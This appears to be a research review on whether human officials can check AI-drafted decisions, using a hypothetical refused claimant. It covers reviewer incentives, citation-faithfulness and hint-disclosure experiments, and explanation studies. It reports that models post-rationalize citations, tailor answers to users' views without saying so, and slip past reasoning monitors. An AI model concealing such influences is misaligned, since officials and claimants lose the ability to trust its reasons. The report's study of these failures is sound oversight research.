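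In the example of 1,000 cases, suppose that missing documents caused 30 of the 100 wrong decisions, and that these 30 decisions fail the check only 5 percent of the time, as right decisions do. On average, 28 or 29 of them pass, making up about 70 percent of the 40 wrong decisions that pass. The chance that a given decision was wrong for this reason was 3 percent before the check and is still about 3 percent after a pass. A reviewer who caught all the other errors would detect roughly 70 percent of the total, and rereading the citations would not raise that rate.

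Fok and Weld's mazes have a similar limit, although they do not discuss document retrieval. A valid route proves that a maze has a way through, but if the route crosses a wall, there may still be another way through. They also conjecture that a route to one exit would do little to help someone decide which of three exits is nearest. That person would need the shortest route to each.

This makes some grants easier to verify than refusals. Two documents can show that Ms. Doyle was in hospital and called in time. A refusal for lack of a good reason depends on there being no such documents, which a few cited passages cannot show. To check it, the official needs information from outside the rationale, such as a full list of the file's contents, a new search, or the appeal itself. Ms. Doyle wrote that she had been in hospital, so anyone who read her letter would know that a discharge record should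 exist.

### Whether the reviewer bothers to check

All of this assumes that the reviewer performs the check. Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022), in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making*, treat that as a choice. People can accept the system's answer, which takes no effort, or engage with the task by verifying the answer or working it out themselves. They weigh the effort of each option against what they expect to gain, though not necessarily consciously. In a simple version of this account, a reviewer checks a case only if

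$$p \times d \times B > c$$

where *p* is the chance that the decision is wrong, *d* is the chance that checking will reveal it, *B* is what catching an error is worth to the reviewer, and *c* is the effort of checking.

A rationale can therefore help by lowering *c* or raising *d*. It does neither if reading it takes as much work as doing the task. Vasconcelos and colleagues think this is why many earlier experiments found no benefit. In one experiment, following the AI's explanation of its answer to a reading-comprehension question took about as much effort as reading the passage.

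The rival view is that overreliance is a bias, in which the mere presence of an explanation increases trust or fixes the system's answer in the reader's mind. If people choose whether to check the answer, an agency can reduce overreliance by making checks easier or more rewarding, but if they are biased, it has to change the procedure, for instance by making officials decide before they see the draft. In the maze experiments of Vasconcelos and colleagues, a highlighted route reduced overreliance in the hardest mazes but not in easier ones, while the same route written out in words did no better than no explanation. These results favour the view that people choose whether to check, though they do not rule out bias.

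Their mazes were also unusually favorable to the checker. Whenever the AI was wrong, its route went through a wall, so anyone who traced the whole route was certain to find the mistake. The experiments varied the effort required for a check that was almost perfectly informative. An official reading a legal rationale has to make that effort without knowing whether a wrong decision would leave a detectable error in the rationale.

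Making a recommendation easier to check can also discourage people from looking further. *Attribution and Persuasion* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2024) models a decision-maker who disagrees with an AI system and can gather more evidence. When the system reveals the inputs behind its recommendation, the decision-maker can judge whether the recommendation seems sensible without examining those inputs personally, and may rely on it. When the system gives only a recommendation, more evidence becomes more valuable, and the decision-maker may investigate further and decide more accurately. In Ms. Doyle's case, an official who sees the call log quoted in the draft would have less reason to open the file, which contains the discharge letter. The argument applies less directly to officials who start from a draft, because the decision-maker in the model has already made an initial decision that conflicts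 with the recommendation.

### What better explanations do to attention

*Beyond the Black Box*, by Boyacı, Canyakmaz and de Véricourt, combines the value of evidence and the burden of effort in a single model. The system is either reliable, and its answer is right, or unreliable, and its answer is a coin toss. The person does not know which. The explanation is a reassuring or worrying hint that is correct with probability *ξ*, ranging from worthless at *ξ* = 0.5 to perfect at *ξ* = 1. Its likelihood ratio is *ξ*/(1 − *ξ*).

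After seeing the answer and the hint, the person can study the case, at a cost that depends on how much uncertainty the study removes. They stop when their confidence in one of the two outcomes reaches

$$\frac{e^{1/\lambda}}{e^{1/\lambda}+1}$$

where *λ* is the cost of mental effort. A tired or hurried person has a high *λ* and stops sooner. Someone who is already more confident than this does not study the case at all.

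The table puts invented numbers into these formulas. Grant and refusal are equally likely to be correct, the system is reliable half the time and so gives the right answer in 75 percent of cases, and the reviewer stops at 80 percent confidence.

| | No explanation (*ξ* = 0.5) | Weak explanation (*ξ* = 0.6) | Strong explanation (*ξ* = 0.9) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection rate | 27% | 27% | 67% |
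| Harmful override rate | 2% | 2% | 6% |
| Final accuracy | 80% | 80% | 87.5% |
| Average effort (none = 100) | 100 | 89 | 152 |

With no explanation, the system's answer alone makes the reviewer 75 percent confident, and a little study brings this to 80 percent. The weak explanation moves the starting point to 80 percent when it is reassuring and 70 percent when it is worrying. The reviewer ends at 80 percent either way, so the explanation saves some work but does not improve accuracy. The strong explanation moves confidence to 95 percent, where the reviewer accepts without further study, or to 55 percent, where the reviewer has to start almost from the beginning. It improves accuracy but raises average effort by half.

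Boyacı and colleagues prove more generally that, up to a threshold, more informative explanations reduce effort without changing accuracy. Beyond that threshold, overreliance falls and overall accuracy rises, although people also reject more correct answers. Explanations can increase effort when people are short of time, the task is complex and they doubt the system, which is when an agency would most want explanations to save work. In this example, even a perfect hint would raise the detection rate only to 80 percent, because a reviewer who learns that the system is guessing must still decide the case.

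For written rationales, the model's most doubtful assumption is that people know how informative an explanation is. Suppose every rationale is reassuring, whether the decision is right or wrong, but the reviewer treats it like the strong explanation in the table. The reviewer would be 95 percent confident in every decision and accept them all. Final accuracy would fall to the system's own 75 percent, below the 80 percent that the reviewer achieves with no explanation.

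### Why rare errors are costly to catch

As the system improves, each remaining error takes longer to find. Suppose a reviewer spends 10 minutes on each of 1,000 cases, or about 167 hours in total, and catches 60 percent of the errors. If 10 percent of the decisions are wrong, the reviewer catches 60 errors, at about 2.8 hours each. If 2 percent are wrong, the same work catches 12 errors, at about 14 hours each. These hours per error are also the break-even values of *B* in the inequality above, so a reviewer who follows that rule would check only if catching an error were worth that much of their time.

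Cited reasons could offset this. If they cut each check from ten minutes to two without lowering the detection rate, catching an error would again take 2.8 hours at a 2 percent error rate. If they saved the same time but lowered the detection rate to 20 percent, it would take more than 8 hours.

Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon of the Wharton School call the resulting incentive problem the human-AI contracting paradox. Because an employer usually cannot observe how carefully someone checks, it has to reward results, and when the system is nearly always right, a careless reviewer's results look almost the same as a diligent one's. Yin, Su and Li (2026), in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox*, prove a general version. Let *p* again be the system's error rate, *e* the reviewer's effort, *q*(*e*) the share of errors that this effort catches, and *R* the payment for each correct final decision.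 Expected pay per case is

$$R\,[\,1 - p + p\,q(e)\,]$$

The reviewer influences only the last term, which shrinks as *p* falls. In Yin and colleagues' illustration, *q*(*e*) = *e* and the cost of effort is *e*²/2, so the reviewer chooses *e* = *Rp*. A 60 percent detection rate then requires a payment of 6 units per correct decision when the system is wrong 10 percent of the time, and 30 units when it is wrong 2 percent of the time. Most of that money is paid for decisions the system already got right.

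Yin and colleagues show that even with more elaborate bonuses based on accuracy, the payment needed to sustain any given effort grows without limit as errors become rarer, although possibly more slowly than with simpler bonuses. Randomly auditing the reviewer's real cases does not help either, because nearly all of them would be correct anyway.

The proofs assume that payments cannot be negative and that reviewers care only about money and effort. Salaried officials may also care about claimants, the law or their own reputation, and an employer can discipline them. These motives and the threat of discipline could keep reviewers careful even when the system rarely makes errors, but an agency that relies on them should check that they do. In an experiment by Dell'Acqua that Collins describes in *Human-AI collaboration*, recruiters given a better AI spent less time on each résumé than those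 given a worse one.

According to a summary by the Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, the paradox can lead a rational organisation to limit its use of AI, to drop the reviewer and accept occasional failures, or even to prefer a less reliable system that keeps people alert. The summary also recommends systems with predictable weaknesses, so that people can concentrate on the cases likely to be wrong. If 200 of the 1,000 appeals involved hospital stays and contained 16 of the 20 errors, checking only those 200 would take about 3.5 hours per error caught instead of 14. However, the reviewer would miss the other four errors, and under the ICO's draft guidance the 800 unchecked decisions would count as solely automated.

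Yin and colleagues propose planting cases in which the system's answer is deliberately wrong and paying a bonus to reviewers who correct them. The reward for effort then depends on how many cases the employer plants, even if the system becomes more accurate. If an agency planted errors in 5 percent of cases and the system was wrong in 2 percent of the rest, about 7 percent of the drafts an official reviews would be wrong. Because the agency knows the right answers to the planted cases, it could also estimate how often its officials catch errors.

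The planted errors have to resemble real ones, or reviewers will learn to recognise them. Yin and colleagues suggest either altering the system's output or reusing past mistakes that people have corrected. The second method preserves the natural mix of errors, but only of those somebody caught, which probably include few caused by missing documents. An agency could plant errors of this kind by withholding a document from the search while leaving it in the file, and an official who checked only the citations would miss them.

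## Tests on models: do citations and reasons show what produced the answer?

An official reading Ms. Doyle's refusal cannot tell whether the 14-day limit or the old caseworker's note caused it. A researcher with access to the model can change something in the prompt, run the model again and see what else changes. Most tests of faithfulness work this way. Some check for changes in the citation, some in the written reasons, and some in the decision.

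### What makes a citation faithful

Wallat and colleagues define a faithful citation by three conditions. For a statement *s* that cites a passage *a*:

- *a* is one of the passages that the system retrieved;
- *a* supports *s*;
- *a* had a causal effect on *s*.

In their example, a model answers "Berlin" when asked for the capital of Germany. If the model took the answer from a passage that names the capital, and cites that passage, the citation is faithful. If the answer came from training and the model then found a passage that agreed, the citation is correct but post-rationalized. A model that only matches words might cite a passage about Berlin's nightlife.

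The second condition excludes citations to passages that a model used but misread, even though these citations can help an official find errors. Suppose the miscounted deadline did cause Ms. Doyle's refusal. Rule 14(2) then influenced the draft, but it does not support the draft's sentence about the 14 days, which leaves out "of discharge". The citation is therefore not faithful by this definition, although it leads the official straight to the passage that the model misread.

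Readers can't see causal influence in the text itself, so Wallat and colleagues derive two consequences that researchers can test. If someone changes the relevant information in the cited passage, the model should either change its statement or reach it by another route, such as a different passage or its own memory. If someone adds irrelevant text to the prompt, the citation should stay the same as long as the answer does.

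### The planting test

Their experiment tests the second consequence. They used Command R+, a model with 104 billion parameters that Cohere built for RAG, and gave it questions from real users that can be answered from Wikipedia. The model answered each question with citations. The researchers then copied a cited statement, usually two to four tokens such as "Emperor penguin", into a different passage, ran the model again, and checked whether it now cited the altered passage for that statement. A stray phrase is not evidence, so a citation to it suggests that the model was matching words.

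The result depended heavily on where the researchers planted the words. The model cited a random document containing them in 12 percent of cases (116 of 936), compared with 55 percent for passages it had already cited for something else and 57 percent for passages it had judged relevant but not cited.

The last figure is the source of the paper's 2024 headline claim that up to 57 percent of citations lack faithfulness. It is the share of trials in which planted words attracted a citation, for one model in one condition. It excludes the 30 to 37 percent of reruns in which the original statement did not reappear. It does not estimate how many citations in an ordinary answer are unfaithful, though some authors quote it that way. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026), for example, applies it to "current attributed RAG systems" in general.

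### What a control changes

Khan and Bhuyan (2026), in *Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations*, repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, an open model with 7 billion parameters. In one case they asked who plays the Joker in the film *The Dark Knight*. The model named Heath Ledger and cited the first of its five passages, an article about him. The fourth passage was a plot summary of a Batman cartoon that mentioned neither Ledger nor the film. The researchers added four words from the model's own answer, "Heath Ledger plays the", to the end of that summary. The model then gave the same answer but cited the summary, although the article about Ledger was still in the prompt.

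A raw count of such cases can mislead, because the model might have cited the altered passage anyway. Khan and Bhuyan therefore compare each planted prompt with a control, which is the same prompt without the planted words:

$$\text{Attr} = P(\text{cite} \mid \text{planted}) - P(\text{cite} \mid \text{control})$$

The difference is the effect of the planting itself. The table shows this effect for four sets of about 500 questions each, counting only citations attached to the sentence that the planted words came from. The first three sets draw on Wikipedia, and the fourth, RAGTruth, draws on other web pages.

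| Question set | Words planted in an uncited passage | In a passage from another question | In a passage cited for another sentence |
|---|---|---|---|
| Natural Questions | 14.0% | 10.8% | 13.0% |
| QAMPARI | 9.1% | 4.4% | 13.0% |
| HAGRID | 14.8% | 7.6% | 19.7% |
| RAGTruth | 2.9% | 2.1% | 10.6% |

The first column is the main measure. On two of the three Wikipedia sets, about one citation in seven moved to a passage whose only connection with the claim was four words pasted into it. The rate was much lower on RAGTruth, and Khan and Bhuyan could not explain why. An agency therefore cannot assume that a rate measured on Wikipedia questions would hold for its own case files.

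The control matters most when the words are planted in a passage that the answer already cites for another sentence. A looser count, which accepts a citation to that passage anywhere in the answer, gives raw rates of 79 to 90 percent. The control rate is 100 percent, because the researchers chose these passages for being cited, so the high raw rates are not evidence of post-rationalization. Planting the words lowered the rate by 10 to 21 percentage points. The stricter count in the last column does show an effect, but only RAGTruth supplied enough questions for a reliable estimate.

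The control does not explain why Wallat and colleagues found 57 percent and Khan and Bhuyan found 14, because deleting the planted words from an uncited passage restores the original prompt, so the control rate is always zero. The two studies used different models, and Khan and Bhuyan counted every rerun, including those in which the planted words did not reappear. Their prompt also allowed exactly one citation per sentence, so a planted passage had to replace the original source, whereas Command R+ could cite a planted passage alongside others. No experiment has yet tested which of these differences explains the gap.

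Khan and Bhuyan also asked whether training a model to answer correctly makes it cite more faithfully. They tested three search agents, Search-R1, ReSearch and R-Search. The developers of all three had trained the same Qwen model by rewarding final answers that matched a reference answer. None of the agents cited detectably more faithfully than the original model. Search-R1 and ReSearch stayed within about four points of it. R-Search was worse on all four sets, including by a statistically significant 3 points on RAGTruth. The study would probably have detected a change of about 7 points, so it excludes a large benefit but not a small one.

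The likely reason is that the reward never depended on the citations, so an agent that found the right answer but cited the wrong passage still received the full reward. Khan and Bhuyan suggest adding the planting test to training and penalising the model whenever its citation follows the planted words.

These results come from small models answering short factual questions in English, with one prompt. The planted words always came at the end of a passage, where they may have been especially noticeable. Giving every model the same five passages made the comparison fair but took the search agents out of their usual setting, because they had learned to run their own searches. Search-R1 declined to answer up to 52 percent of the questions in a set.

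### Whether a moved citation means an unused source

Khan and Bhuyan describe the cartoon summary as a source that the model "did not use", which seems right, since the model had given the same answer before the summary was planted. But the test does not show whether the model used the article about Ledger, because the article stayed in the prompt throughout. The model may have known the answer from training, or it may have read it in the article both times and then chosen a citation by matching words.

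Khan and Bhuyan themselves also suggest that, once the words are in the passage, a model that cites it might just be following the instruction to answer from the passages. This is a weak defence in the Ledger case, because the pasted fragment breaks off before naming a role, but they have not checked by hand how often it applies in other cases.

A citation that doesn't change is also weak evidence of faithfulness. A model that answers from memory and then cites the best match will keep citing the original article if that article matches better than the altered passage. The 14 percent therefore measures how easily irrelevant text can change citations, not the minimum or maximum share that are unfaithful.

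If an agency planted the phrase "reports it within 14 days" in Ms. Doyle's discharge letter and the model then cited the letter instead of Rule 14(2), the agency would learn that the model's citations are unreliable. But to learn whether the deadline had caused the refusal, the agency would have to change or remove the rule and see whether the decision changed.

### How one model chooses its citations

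Some researchers look inside the model instead. Van Dort and Heuss (2026), in *How Do LLMs Cite?*, studied Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, an open model with 8 billion parameters. They gave it a question, such as what the capital of Uganda is, and a one-sentence document with the answer, such as "Kampala is the capital of Uganda". They told it to cite the document if it was relevant, and otherwise to answer from memory without a citation. They then asked the same question with an irrelevant document of similar structure.

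A language model processes text in layers, and each layer produces numbers called activations. The researchers copied selected activations from one run into the other and measured how far the model's preference shifted between writing an opening bracket, which starts a citation, and a full stop, which ends the sentence. They call the run with the relevant document "clean" and the other "corrupted":

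$$\text{Score} = \frac{\text{patched} - \text{corrupted}}{\text{clean} - \text{corrupted}}$$

Each term measures how strongly the model prefers the bracket to the full stop. A score of 1 means the copied activations fully restored the preference for a citation, and 0 means they had no effect.

The citation depended on many components, and one of the most important steps was matching names. Early layers detected that "Uganda" appeared in both the document and the question, and later layers used this match to determine whether the model cited. The activations at the answer itself, "Kampala", were not among the strongest influences, though one would expect them to be decisive if the citation recorded where the answer came from.

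The researchers also changed the citations directly. Strengthening the relevant components by 20 percent restored more than 90 percent of missing citations with almost no effect on the answers. On harder questions with several documents, however, strengthening the same components also raised the share of correct answers from 55 to 64 percent. Weakening another set by 40 percent removed 9 of 13 unwarranted citations but slightly reduced accuracy. These results suggest that the model produces its answers and citations by partly separate processes.

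Van Dort and Heuss did not trace how the model produced its answers, so they could not establish that it had not used the document. They studied one small model, mostly with a single document. Still, the result fits the planting tests, in which a few shared words could change which document the model cited. Matching names would also be a poor way to choose citations from a case file, because nearly every document in Ms. Doyle's file contains her name. Whether larger models choose citations the same way remains untested.

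### Citations that do not support the statement

A citation can also fail in a simpler way, when the cited passage does not support the statement. A reviewer can detect this without access to the model, but only by reading the passage. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) tested AI agents on open questions in biomedical research and audited 4,863 of their citations. About 0.7 percent referred to records that did not exist. Of 4,649 real ones, 15.9 percent did not support the claim, so checking that a source exists would have missed most of the bad citations. This agrees with de Martim's argument about legal systems. The 15.9 percent is approximate because the judge, GLM-5.1, was one of the models under test and read only titles and abstracts. It may have rejected some citations where the full paper supports the claim.

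Commercial research agents also vary in citation quality. *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents* (2026) summarises two benchmarks. In one, which used 100 PhD-level research tasks, the cited page supported the claim for 78 percent of citations from OpenAI's Deep Research and 94 percent from Claude with search. The other used tasks from real use of the search product Perplexity, and the best system scored 65 percent for citation quality. That score comes from a grading scheme, so it isn't directly comparable with the first benchmark's results. The grading criteria for medicine and law, the fields closest to decisions about individual people, had the most penalties.

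*Cited but Not Verified* (2026) found that as AI agents searched more deeply, their cited claims became less factually accurate, while surface measures of citation quality stayed the same. An agency that gave its model more documents could therefore get drafts that contain more errors but look equally well sourced.

In *Why RAGs Hallucinate*, do Rosario, Younes and Pires (2026) examined wrong answers directly. All three work for CustomGPT.ai, which sells one of the systems they tested, but they published their logs, and its product did not come first on their main score. They loaded the same 1,000 documents into RAG products from CustomGPT.ai, OpenAI and Google, and asked each product 1,000 factual questions three times. On questions the documents could answer, CustomGPT.ai's product gave 64 wrong answers, 98 percent of them with sources, and Google's Gemini gave 70, all with sources. OpenAI's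 product did not report comparable information.

These percentages are less bad than they sound, because Gemini attached retrieved material to practically every answer, right or wrong. A source was about as likely to accompany a wrong answer as a right one (a likelihood ratio close to 1), so its presence did not indicate whether the answer was correct.

Eighteen of the questions are more revealing about faithfulness, because the documents collected for them turned out to lack the relevant fact. Over three rounds, Gemini answered these questions 53 of 54 times, OpenAI's product 12 times and CustomGPT.ai's 9 times. The right response was to decline, which the instructions to Gemini and OpenAI's product explicitly allowed. Of Gemini's 53 answers, 33 were factually correct. The documents could not have supplied them, so the model almost certainly relied on what it learned in training.

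Eighteen questions are enough to show a clear gap between Gemini and the others, but too few to make the small difference between OpenAI and CustomGPT.ai meaningful. Training data would be little help with Ms. Doyle's discharge date, which is not public. According to Do Rosario and colleagues, a system that always answers would probably invent facts about private records, though they did not test this.

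An example from Leung and colleagues shows how such an answer can look carefully worked out. They asked a system for a company's total liabilities at the end of 2019. The system did not have enough information to answer, but its model started from $150 million, subtracted amounts for an acquisition, a financing and an investment, added an amount for a restructuring, and reported $85 million. Leung and colleagues attribute the calculation to the model's own financial knowledge.

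### What written reasons leave out

Citations cover only part of a rationale. To test the rest, researchers add a cue to the prompt, such as a remark that favours one answer. When the model's answer shifts towards the favoured one, they check whether its written reasoning mentions the cue. In 2023 Turpin and colleagues used this test to show that models could justify an answer without acknowledging the cue that had influenced it.

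Many newer models write out long reasoning before they answer. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026), in a review of earlier work, reports that these reasoning models are more faithful than other models. But it also cites a 2025 finding by Chen and colleagues that reasoning models often mentioned a hint in fewer than 20 percent of the cases where they had relied on it.

How often a model acknowledges a hint also depends heavily on the type of hint. *Lie to Me* (2026) describes an experiment by Cornish and Rogers with 445 logic puzzles, in which the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 acknowledged 94.6 percent of harmful hints but fewer than 2 percent of helpful ones. A test that used only one type would have made the model appear to acknowledge hints either almost always or almost never.

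In most of these tests, the cue is in the user's message, but in a RAG system an improper influence is more likely to come from a retrieved document, as with the caseworker's note. Gema, Rajani and colleagues (2026) compared the two situations using a test called FACE-Eval on 15 open models with 4 billion to 1.6 trillion parameters. One scenario concerns a county board's vote on resettling Afghan refugees. The prompt contains evidence of the user's political views, either as a summary or as raw material such as emails and browsing history. This evidence appears either in the user's message or in the result of a call to an outside tool, which is also how an agent receives documents it looks up.

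The researchers measured how often the answer took the side that the cue favoured (the cue-following rate, CFR) and how often, in those cases, the reasoning stated a decision to tailor the answer to the user's views (the verbalized commitment rate, VCR). The share of all cued cases in which the model followed the cue without stating that decision is then

$$\text{UAR} = \text{CFR} \times (1 - \text{VCR})$$

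If the answer follows the user's view in 50 percent of cases, and the reasoning includes the decision to follow it in 20 percent of those, that decision goes unstated in 40 percent of all cases.

All 15 models stated the decision less often when the cue came from a tool than when the same text was in the user's message. Averaged over summaries and raw material, the gap ranged from 8 percentage points for GLM 5.2 to 77 for OLMo 3.1-32B. All 15 also stated it less often for raw material than for a summary. They therefore stated it least often for raw material from a tool, the condition closest to an old note in a retrieved case file.

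Instructions helped only a little. Asking the models to attribute relevant information to its source narrowed the gap between tool results and user messages in seven of them, but sometimes only because they became less open about cues in user messages. Telling the models that someone would monitor their reasoning changed the gap by at most 7 points and did not reliably close it. The researchers then asked two other models to detect when an answer had adopted the user's preference. Seeing the reasoning did not detectably help the newer one, GPT-5.6-Luna, when the cue had come from a tool.

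The exact rates are somewhat uncertain. Each scenario appears with cues for both sides, so some answers would match the cue even if the model had ignored it. Gema and colleagues leave out cases where the model took a firm position without any cue, which reduces this problem but does not eliminate it. They also apply a strict standard, counting reasoning as a failure if it mentions the user's views without stating a decision to follow them. Disclosure rates were higher for every model with a second AI judge, but the main comparisons still held.

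The questions were matters of opinion or approach, and the researchers examined the models' working, which an official might never see. If a system writes a separate, tidier explanation for the official, an influence missing from the working would be unlikely to appear in that explanation except by chance.

Lanham and colleagues altered the reasoning itself by cutting it short, inserting mistakes or paraphrasing it, and then checked whether the answer changed. This tests whether the reasoning affects the answer, which matters for systems that write their reasons before the decision. But reasons can affect a decision and still be incomplete. The model might misread the deadline only because the note made Ms. Doyle seem unreliable, and then refuse her because of the sentence it wrote about the deadline.

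### Removing sources to see whether the decision changes

An agency can remove documents and see whether the decision changes, instead of asking the model what it relied on. *ContextCite* (Cohen-Wang, Shah and colleagues, 2024) turns this idea into a method for scoring sources. The method looks for the sources that caused the model to make a statement, which may not be the sources that support it. If a model misreads a passage, it can find that passage even when nothing in the prompt supports the model's statement.

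The method reruns the model on random selections of the sources, usually single sentences, and records how likely the original response is each time. For a selection *v*, where *v*ᵢ is 1 if source *i* is present and 0 if it is absent, it fits the equation

$$\log\frac{f(v)}{1-f(v)} \approx b + \sum_i w_i v_i$$

Here *f*(*v*) is the probability of the original response, *b* is a constant, and the weight *w*ᵢ is the score for source *i*. The fitting procedure sets most weights to zero, because a statement usually depends on only a few sources. In one example, 32 reruns were enough to score 98 sentences.

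Cohen-Wang and colleagues tested the scores on two small models by removing the top-ranked sources and measuring how much less likely the response became. Their method did at least as well as the alternatives, which included picking the sentences most similar to the response. When they hid a malicious instruction in the documents, that instruction received the highest score more than 95 percent of the time. This is encouraging for cases like the caseworker's note, where a passage the draft never mentions may have determined the result.

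In *Rule-Based Explanations for Retrieval-Augmented LLM Systems*, Rorseth, Godfrey and colleagues (2025) express the results as if-then rules. Under a retention rule, the output always has some property when certain sources are present, whatever else is in the prompt. An omission rule works the same way for sources that are absent. To confirm a rule, their program has to test every combination of the remaining sources.

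Suppose Ms. Doyle's agency tests Rule 14(2), the call log and the caseworker's note, leaving the rest of the prompt unchanged. The table shows what it would find if the misread deadline caused the refusal and what it would find if the note did.

| Passages in the prompt | If the deadline caused the refusal | If the note caused the refusal |
|---|---|---|
| Rule, log, note | Refused | Refused |
| Rule, log | Refused | Granted |
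| Rule, note | Refused | Refused |
| Log, note | Granted | Refused |
| Rule only | Refused | Granted |
| Log only | Granted | Granted |
| Note only | Granted | Refused |
| None | Granted | Granted |

In the middle column, the model refuses whenever Rule 14(2) is present. In the last column, it refuses whenever the note is present. The original draft would be the same in both cases and cite the rule, but the reruns differ. The reruns therefore come closer than the model's citations to showing what the model "actually applied", in the CJEU's phrase.

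The program starts with all three passages and removes them step by step, without having to try all eight combinations. If the model grants the appeal with only the log and the note present, no rule based on either of those alone can hold, so the program skips the smaller combinations. In either column, it would find the retention rule after five runs.

A real model's answer can vary from run to run. When it does, *The Deterministic Horizon* defines a document's score as the probability of the output with the document present minus the probability with it removed. If the model refused in 95 percent of runs with the note and 15 percent without it, the note's score would be 0.80.

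The computation needed rises quickly with the number of passages, since ten passages have 1,024 combinations. In tests on questions that needed two sources, Rorseth and colleagues' program used about 500 model calls to find all the retention rules for ten passages, about 250 for the omission rules, and about 750 for both. They estimate a few minutes per question. For 1,000 appeals, the retention rules alone would take about 500,000 extra calls. The scoring method, at 32 runs per appeal, would take 32,000, but it gives approximate weights instead of rules that hold for every combination. An agency could also limit these tests to a sample of decisions or to cases that a claimant challenges.

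Removing a source may not reveal its influence if the same information is elsewhere in the prompt. Ms. Doyle's appeal also gives the date of her call, so deleting the call log changes nothing in the table, although the model may well have taken the date from the log. A similar problem arises when the model writes its reasons before its decision. ContextCite can score a single statement while keeping the text before it fixed. If that text already says that Ms. Doyle reported her stay too late, the word "refused" will remain likely whatever the agency removes, so the agency has to rerun the whole output.

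The model may also fill gaps in the sources from memory. Rorseth and colleagues told three commercial models to answer "N/A" if the sources did not contain the answer, but the models often guessed, and many of the guesses were right. Some of these cases were due to flaws in the question set, such as supposedly irrelevant passages that contained the answer.

Even a perfect result from the reruns can show only that Rule 14(2) drove the refusal, not whether the refusal was correct. The finding that the model refuses whenever the rule is present would be equally true for a claimant who really had missed the deadline. The official still has to read the rule to discover that the 14 days run from discharge.

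## Online experiments: what written reasons do to reviewers' accuracy

Researchers test whether written reasons help people notice errors by giving one group an AI system's answer and another group the same answer with reasons, then comparing both groups' decisions with the truth. In the simplest experiments, the reasons have no citations, so readers can check them only against the evidence already on the screen.

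Experiments on explanations need a comparison group that receives AI answers alone, because an accurate AI system improves most people's decisions even when it gives no reasons. *How explanations from XAI-based decision support affect human task performance* (Haag, 2026) pools 33 studies of classification tasks. People who received AI answers with explanations did 0.52 standard deviations better than people who had no help, but only 0.09 standard deviations better than people who received AI answers alone (95 percent confidence interval 0.01 to 0.16). If people's accuracy in a task has a standard deviation of 10 percentage points, the gain from adding explanations is about 0.9 points.

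Even this may be too high. In the studies Haag rated at low risk of bias, the advantage was 0.05 and could have been due to chance, while in those at high risk it was 0.28. Without the high-risk studies, the pooled advantage falls to 0.07 and is no longer statistically significant.

The explanations in Haag's studies were mostly lists of influential factors, similar past cases, or changes that would have reversed the prediction. No type did significantly better than the others. Reasons in ordinary prose might work better because readers don't have to interpret a chart, but they might also persuade readers more when the answer is wrong.

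### Neutral, persuasive and extreme reasons

In *Human Decision-Making with Persuasive and Narrative LLM Explanations*, Marusich, Dhooghe and colleagues (2026) recruited 320 people online. Half judged whether a secondary-school student had passed a course, and half judged whether an American earned more than $108,000 a year. Everyone saw a table of facts about the person and a prediction from OpenAI's GPT-4o. A quarter of the participants saw only these, while the rest also saw reasons that GPT-4o had written in a neutral style, a persuasive style, or what the prompt called "a propaganda and logical fallacies style".

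One of the cases was a 28-year-old manager who worked 28 hours a week and had made about $32,000 in capital gains. GPT-4o predicted a high income in all three styles. The neutral explanation was that bonuses and stock options could make up for her short hours. The extreme version described her as wielding her college degree "like a sword of triumph" and her short week as a strategic choice. Readers could check that these facts were in the table, but nothing in it established what she earned. The prompts told the model to give its prediction before its reasons, so the reasons could not have influenced the prediction.

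Each participant made 20 decisions after six practice ones. GPT-4o was right in about 67 to 69 percent of the student cases and 72 to 76 percent of the income cases, depending on the style.

The researchers expected more persuasive reasons to lower accuracy, but accuracy did not differ significantly among the four groups (*p* = 0.44). People did, however, follow the prediction significantly more often with neutral reasons than with none. The increase for persuasive reasons fell just short of significance, and extreme reasons had a smaller effect, perhaps because people found them unconvincing.

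Marusich and colleagues then looked separately at right and wrong predictions. People who saw only a prediction followed right ones more often than wrong ones. People who also saw reasons distinguished less well between the two, because the reasons increased reliance on wrong predictions at least as much as on right ones. The researchers had not planned this analysis in advance, so it is weaker evidence than the main result.

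Still, it shows why unchanged accuracy can be misleading. Suppose reasons make people follow the AI 5 percentage points more often, whether it is right or wrong, and that it is right 70 percent of the time. Overall accuracy gains 3.5 points from the cases where the AI is right and loses 1.5 from those where it is wrong. An experiment of this size could miss the net gain of 2 points, but reviewers would be accepting an additional 5 percent of the system's errors.

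Participants learned after every decision whether they had been right, which reviewers rarely find out. An official who approved Ms. Doyle's refusal might never hear about the mistake unless she challenged the decision. The feedback gave participants a chance to learn when GPT-4o was unreliable, which should have helped them catch its errors. But it also helped the prediction-only group and may have narrowed the gap between the groups. The experiment therefore provides little evidence about how reasons affect someone who reads them for months without finding out which were wrong.

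### Laypeople and physicians judging skin images

A larger study, published in *Nature Medicine* in August 2026, separates right from wrong AI answers more clearly. In the 2025 preprint, *Explainable AI as a Double-Edged Sword in Dermatology*, Xu, Hu and colleagues asked 623 laypeople whether each of 12 skin images showed melanoma or a harmless mole. Everyone saw an image classifier's answers, ten right and two wrong, and its confidence levels. Some groups also saw a heat map of the areas that had influenced the classifier, similar images with the same label, or reasons written by GPT-4V, an OpenAI model that can read images. Like the language model in the bank's credit system, GPT-4V only explained an answer that another model had given.

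The table shows how accuracy changed, in percentage points, compared with the participants' decisions without AI.

| What came with the answer | Classifier right | Classifier wrong | All images |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence level only | +8.6 | −14.6 | +4.8 |
| Heat map | +9.5 | −15.3 | +5.5 |
| Similar images | +10.9 | −17.0 | +6.3 |
| Written reasons | +13.4 | −21.1 | +7.7 |

The formats rank in the same order in every column. Formats that improved people's accuracy more when the classifier was right also reduced it more when the classifier was wrong. When the classifier was wrong, written reasons reduced accuracy significantly more than the confidence level alone (*p* = 0.035), though the groups' overall accuracy did not differ significantly.

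Because there were only two possible answers, accuracy on the images the classifier got wrong is the error detection rate. Compared with a bare answer, written reasons therefore lowered error detection by 6.5 points and raised accuracy on the images the classifier got right by 4.8 points. If those effects stayed the same at other levels of classifier accuracy, written reasons would raise overall accuracy whenever the classifier was right more than about 58 percent of the time. An agency that measured only final accuracy would conclude that the reasons were working. Yet participants with AI help averaged 75.8 percent, below the 83.3 percent the classifier would have scored alone, and much of their improvement came from deferring to it.

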